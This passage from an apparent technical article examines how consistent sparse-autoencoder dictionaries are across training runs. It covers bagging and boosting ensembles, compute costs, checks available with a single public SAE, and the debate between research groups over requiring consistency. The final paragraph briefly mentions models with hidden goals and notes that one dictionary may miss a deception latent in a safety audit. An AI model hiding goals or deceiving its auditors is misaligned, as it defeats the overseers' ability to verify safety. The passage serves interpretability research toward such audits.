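On Gemma-2-2B, one SAE explained 92.0% of the variance, while ensembles of eight SAEs explained 97.4% with bagging and 99.5% with boosting. Gadgil and colleagues also report that bagging was more stable than a single SAE. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between each latent and its closest match in any of four repeat runs, which rose from 0.581 for one SAE to 0.633 with bagging.

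That increase comes from giving each latent eight times as many candidates to match. The individual latents are no more reproducible than before, because the members of a bagged ensemble are ordinary SAEs. A second ensemble is still more likely than a second single SAE to contain a counterpart, which is useful in a search. Boosting scored 0.583, barely above a single SAE despite the extra candidates.

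Gadgil and colleagues also trained a single SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble, and its stability was only 0.268. This comparison is fairer in one respect, since both have the same number of candidates. But it doesn't isolate the benefit of training separate SAEs, because they set the large SAE's number of active latents to match the boosted ensemble's total, and in TopK experiments on other models, more active latents reduced agreement.

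Whether bagging helps in practice depends on the task. On Gemma-2-2B, the best single latent for detecting the sentiment of Amazon reviews reached an accuracy of 0.883 in a bagged ensemble and 0.797 in one SAE. On Pythia-70M, bagging was worse than one SAE at removing gender information from a classifier that predicts professions. When the group ablated 20 latents, the score for professors and nurses was 0.039 with one SAE and 0.021 with bagging. The group suggests that the ensemble contained more than 20 similar latents for gender, so some remained after the ablation. But on Pythia-160M, bagging improved the same score from 0.626 to 0.700. Anyone who ablates latents in a bagged ensemble should therefore look for duplicates first.

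### What the extra runs cost

The compute needed for these checks depends on the model, the dictionary's width and the amount of training data. Suppose that training one SAE on 300 million tokens, the amount Chanin used for each run in the comparison of similar designs, takes three hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Three seeds would then take 9 GPU-hours, 12 would take 36 and 20 would take 60. Many research groups have enough compute for this when the finding concerns one layer of a small model.

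The amount of training grows quickly for circuits, which need dictionaries at many layers. The Pythia-70M circuits of Marks and colleagues use 19 SAEs, so 12 seeds would mean training 228. Ensembles also require a lot of training. Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE for their main comparison on 800 million tokens, so an ensemble of eight took 6.4 billion tokens, and they repeated each experiment five times. Researchers can train the members of a bagged ensemble in parallel, but they have to train and run a boosted ensemble in sequence.

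To reduce computation, a group can compute once the language model activations needed for training and feed them to all its SAEs at the same time. If every SAE receives the activations in the same order, however, the experiment tests only the effect of the starting weights. Shuffling them separately for each SAE would also test the effect of data order, but would require more memory or storage.

Evaluation can take more compute than training. To study how scores change during training, Chanin trained 16 SAEs but ran the benchmark suite on 232 saved versions of them. A group that only wants to know whether its own finding holds can avoid most of this compute by running one relevant test on each finished SAE.

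It also makes sense to train the extra dictionaries in stages. One is enough to show that a latent is missing or an ablation has a different effect. If the result holds, a few more can provide an estimate of how often it would fail. Dozens are worth training only when the conclusion depends on a small difference or a precise rate.

### When only one dictionary is available

Many researchers use public SAEs because they can't afford to train their own, but a public collection may not include SAEs trained from a second seed. Paulo and Belrose reported, for example, that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope share a starting seed. Users can still compare SAEs of different widths or sparsity levels at the same layer. A finding that disappears in this comparison depends on which SAE is used, but one that holds may do so partly because the SAEs share a seed.

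Some signs of instability are visible in a single dictionary. Lim and colleagues report that how crowded a latent is by its neighbours predicts its stability. Firing frequency also helps predict stability, but it isn't reliable for individual latents. Paulo and Belrose found that many latents without a counterpart fired more often than latents shared by all nine of their SAEs.

The text of a latent's description can help predict whether the latent is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, 100 labelled descriptions of stable and unstable latents, without saying what the labels meant. It then labelled 100 new descriptions with 88% accuracy. The test had equal numbers of stable and unstable latents, but in the dictionary stable latents outnumbered unstable ones by about five to one. If the error rate is the same for both kinds, only about 58% of the latents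 flagged as unstable at that ratio would really be unstable, so a flag justifies checking a latent but not discarding it.

The strongest check may be to test the conclusion without an SAE, for example with a behavioural test or a linear probe on the original activations. If the results agree with the finding, it no longer depends on one SAE.

Users can also train one new SAE, which can be smaller than the original, at the layer they care about. Finding the same result would be good evidence that it is robust, because the new SAE differs in more than its seed. Failing to find it would be less informative, since the smaller size or shorter training could be the cause.

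### Should the field require consistency?

Song and colleagues want researchers to treat consistency across runs as a standard criterion for judging SAEs and to report it routinely alongside measures such as reconstruction error. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Both groups accept that dictionaries vary between runs, but they disagree about how much of the variation better methods can remove and what a latent must be like to be useful.

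Song and colleagues' argument is strongest for research that treats latents as lasting objects. Labelling thousands of latents takes a lot of work, and other groups can reuse the labels only if they can find the same latents again. The paper's experiments suggest that matching makes this possible for most of a dictionary. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched latents were, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, which included 83% of all pairs, and 1.71 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11. Each average comes from only 20 pairs.

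They also argue that steering, ablation and the removal of biases already assume well-defined latents, so researchers should test that assumption. This argument is convincing when a paper claims that a particular latent causes a behaviour. But if a paper claims only that a certain vector changes the output, that can be true even if no other training run finds the vector.

To show that consistency is possible in principle, Song and colleagues use a uniqueness theorem. It requires that no two different lists of at most $k$ coefficients produce the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition, reconstruct the data perfectly with $k$ active latents, and the data include a suitable set of examples, they must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

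$$n = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

examples, where $F$ is the number of latents. With 16 latents and $k = 3$, that is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, as in the main GPT-2 experiment, it is about $10^{363}$. Fewer examples might be enough, but real SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two of them will agree.

Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between runs fell as dictionaries grew. About a third of latents still had no counterpart after nine runs, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that didn't. Some of the unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, so accepting only consistent latents would discard useful findings.

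Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is achievable, citing their average cosine similarity of 0.80. This doesn't refute Paulo and Belrose, because they used a smaller dictionary, a different measure and settings chosen for high consistency, but it does show that low overlap in one experiment isn't a fixed limit for all SAEs. They also argue, soundly, that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable if its parts are stable.

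One of Song and colleagues' own experiments on artificial data also shows that low agreement between two runs doesn't prove that either run's dictionary is wrong. They gave an SAE 160 latents to represent 80 true directions. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because with spare latents each run can represent the same direction in several acceptable ways.

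Greater consistency may also mean worse reconstruction or more training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues changed the training loss to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, where they suspected many unstable latents lie. This could reduce instability, but it made reconstruction substantially worse. Their pooled SAE avoided that trade-off but required several training runs. A rule that rewarded consistency alone could therefore favour dictionaries that represent less of the model.

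Circuits are the hardest case. Song and colleagues argue that a circuit is suspect if the latents it is built from change between runs. The objection is fair when a diagram presents particular latents as the model's own parts, but it applies less to a claim such as "the model tracks whether the subject is plural", which different latents could support. Even researchers who treat latents only as tools would still have to find the circuit again in another dictionary to defend the broader claim.

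Song and colleagues accept that exploration with one dictionary has value, and demand measured stability only for stronger claims, such as those about causes or safety. If auditors confirm a hidden goal through the model's behaviour, the finding doesn't depend on the same latent recurring in other dictionaries. Researchers can't defend a claim that a model is safe in this way if their evidence is that a search found no latent for deception, because Paulo and Belrose's results give a reason to expect that one dictionary will miss things.
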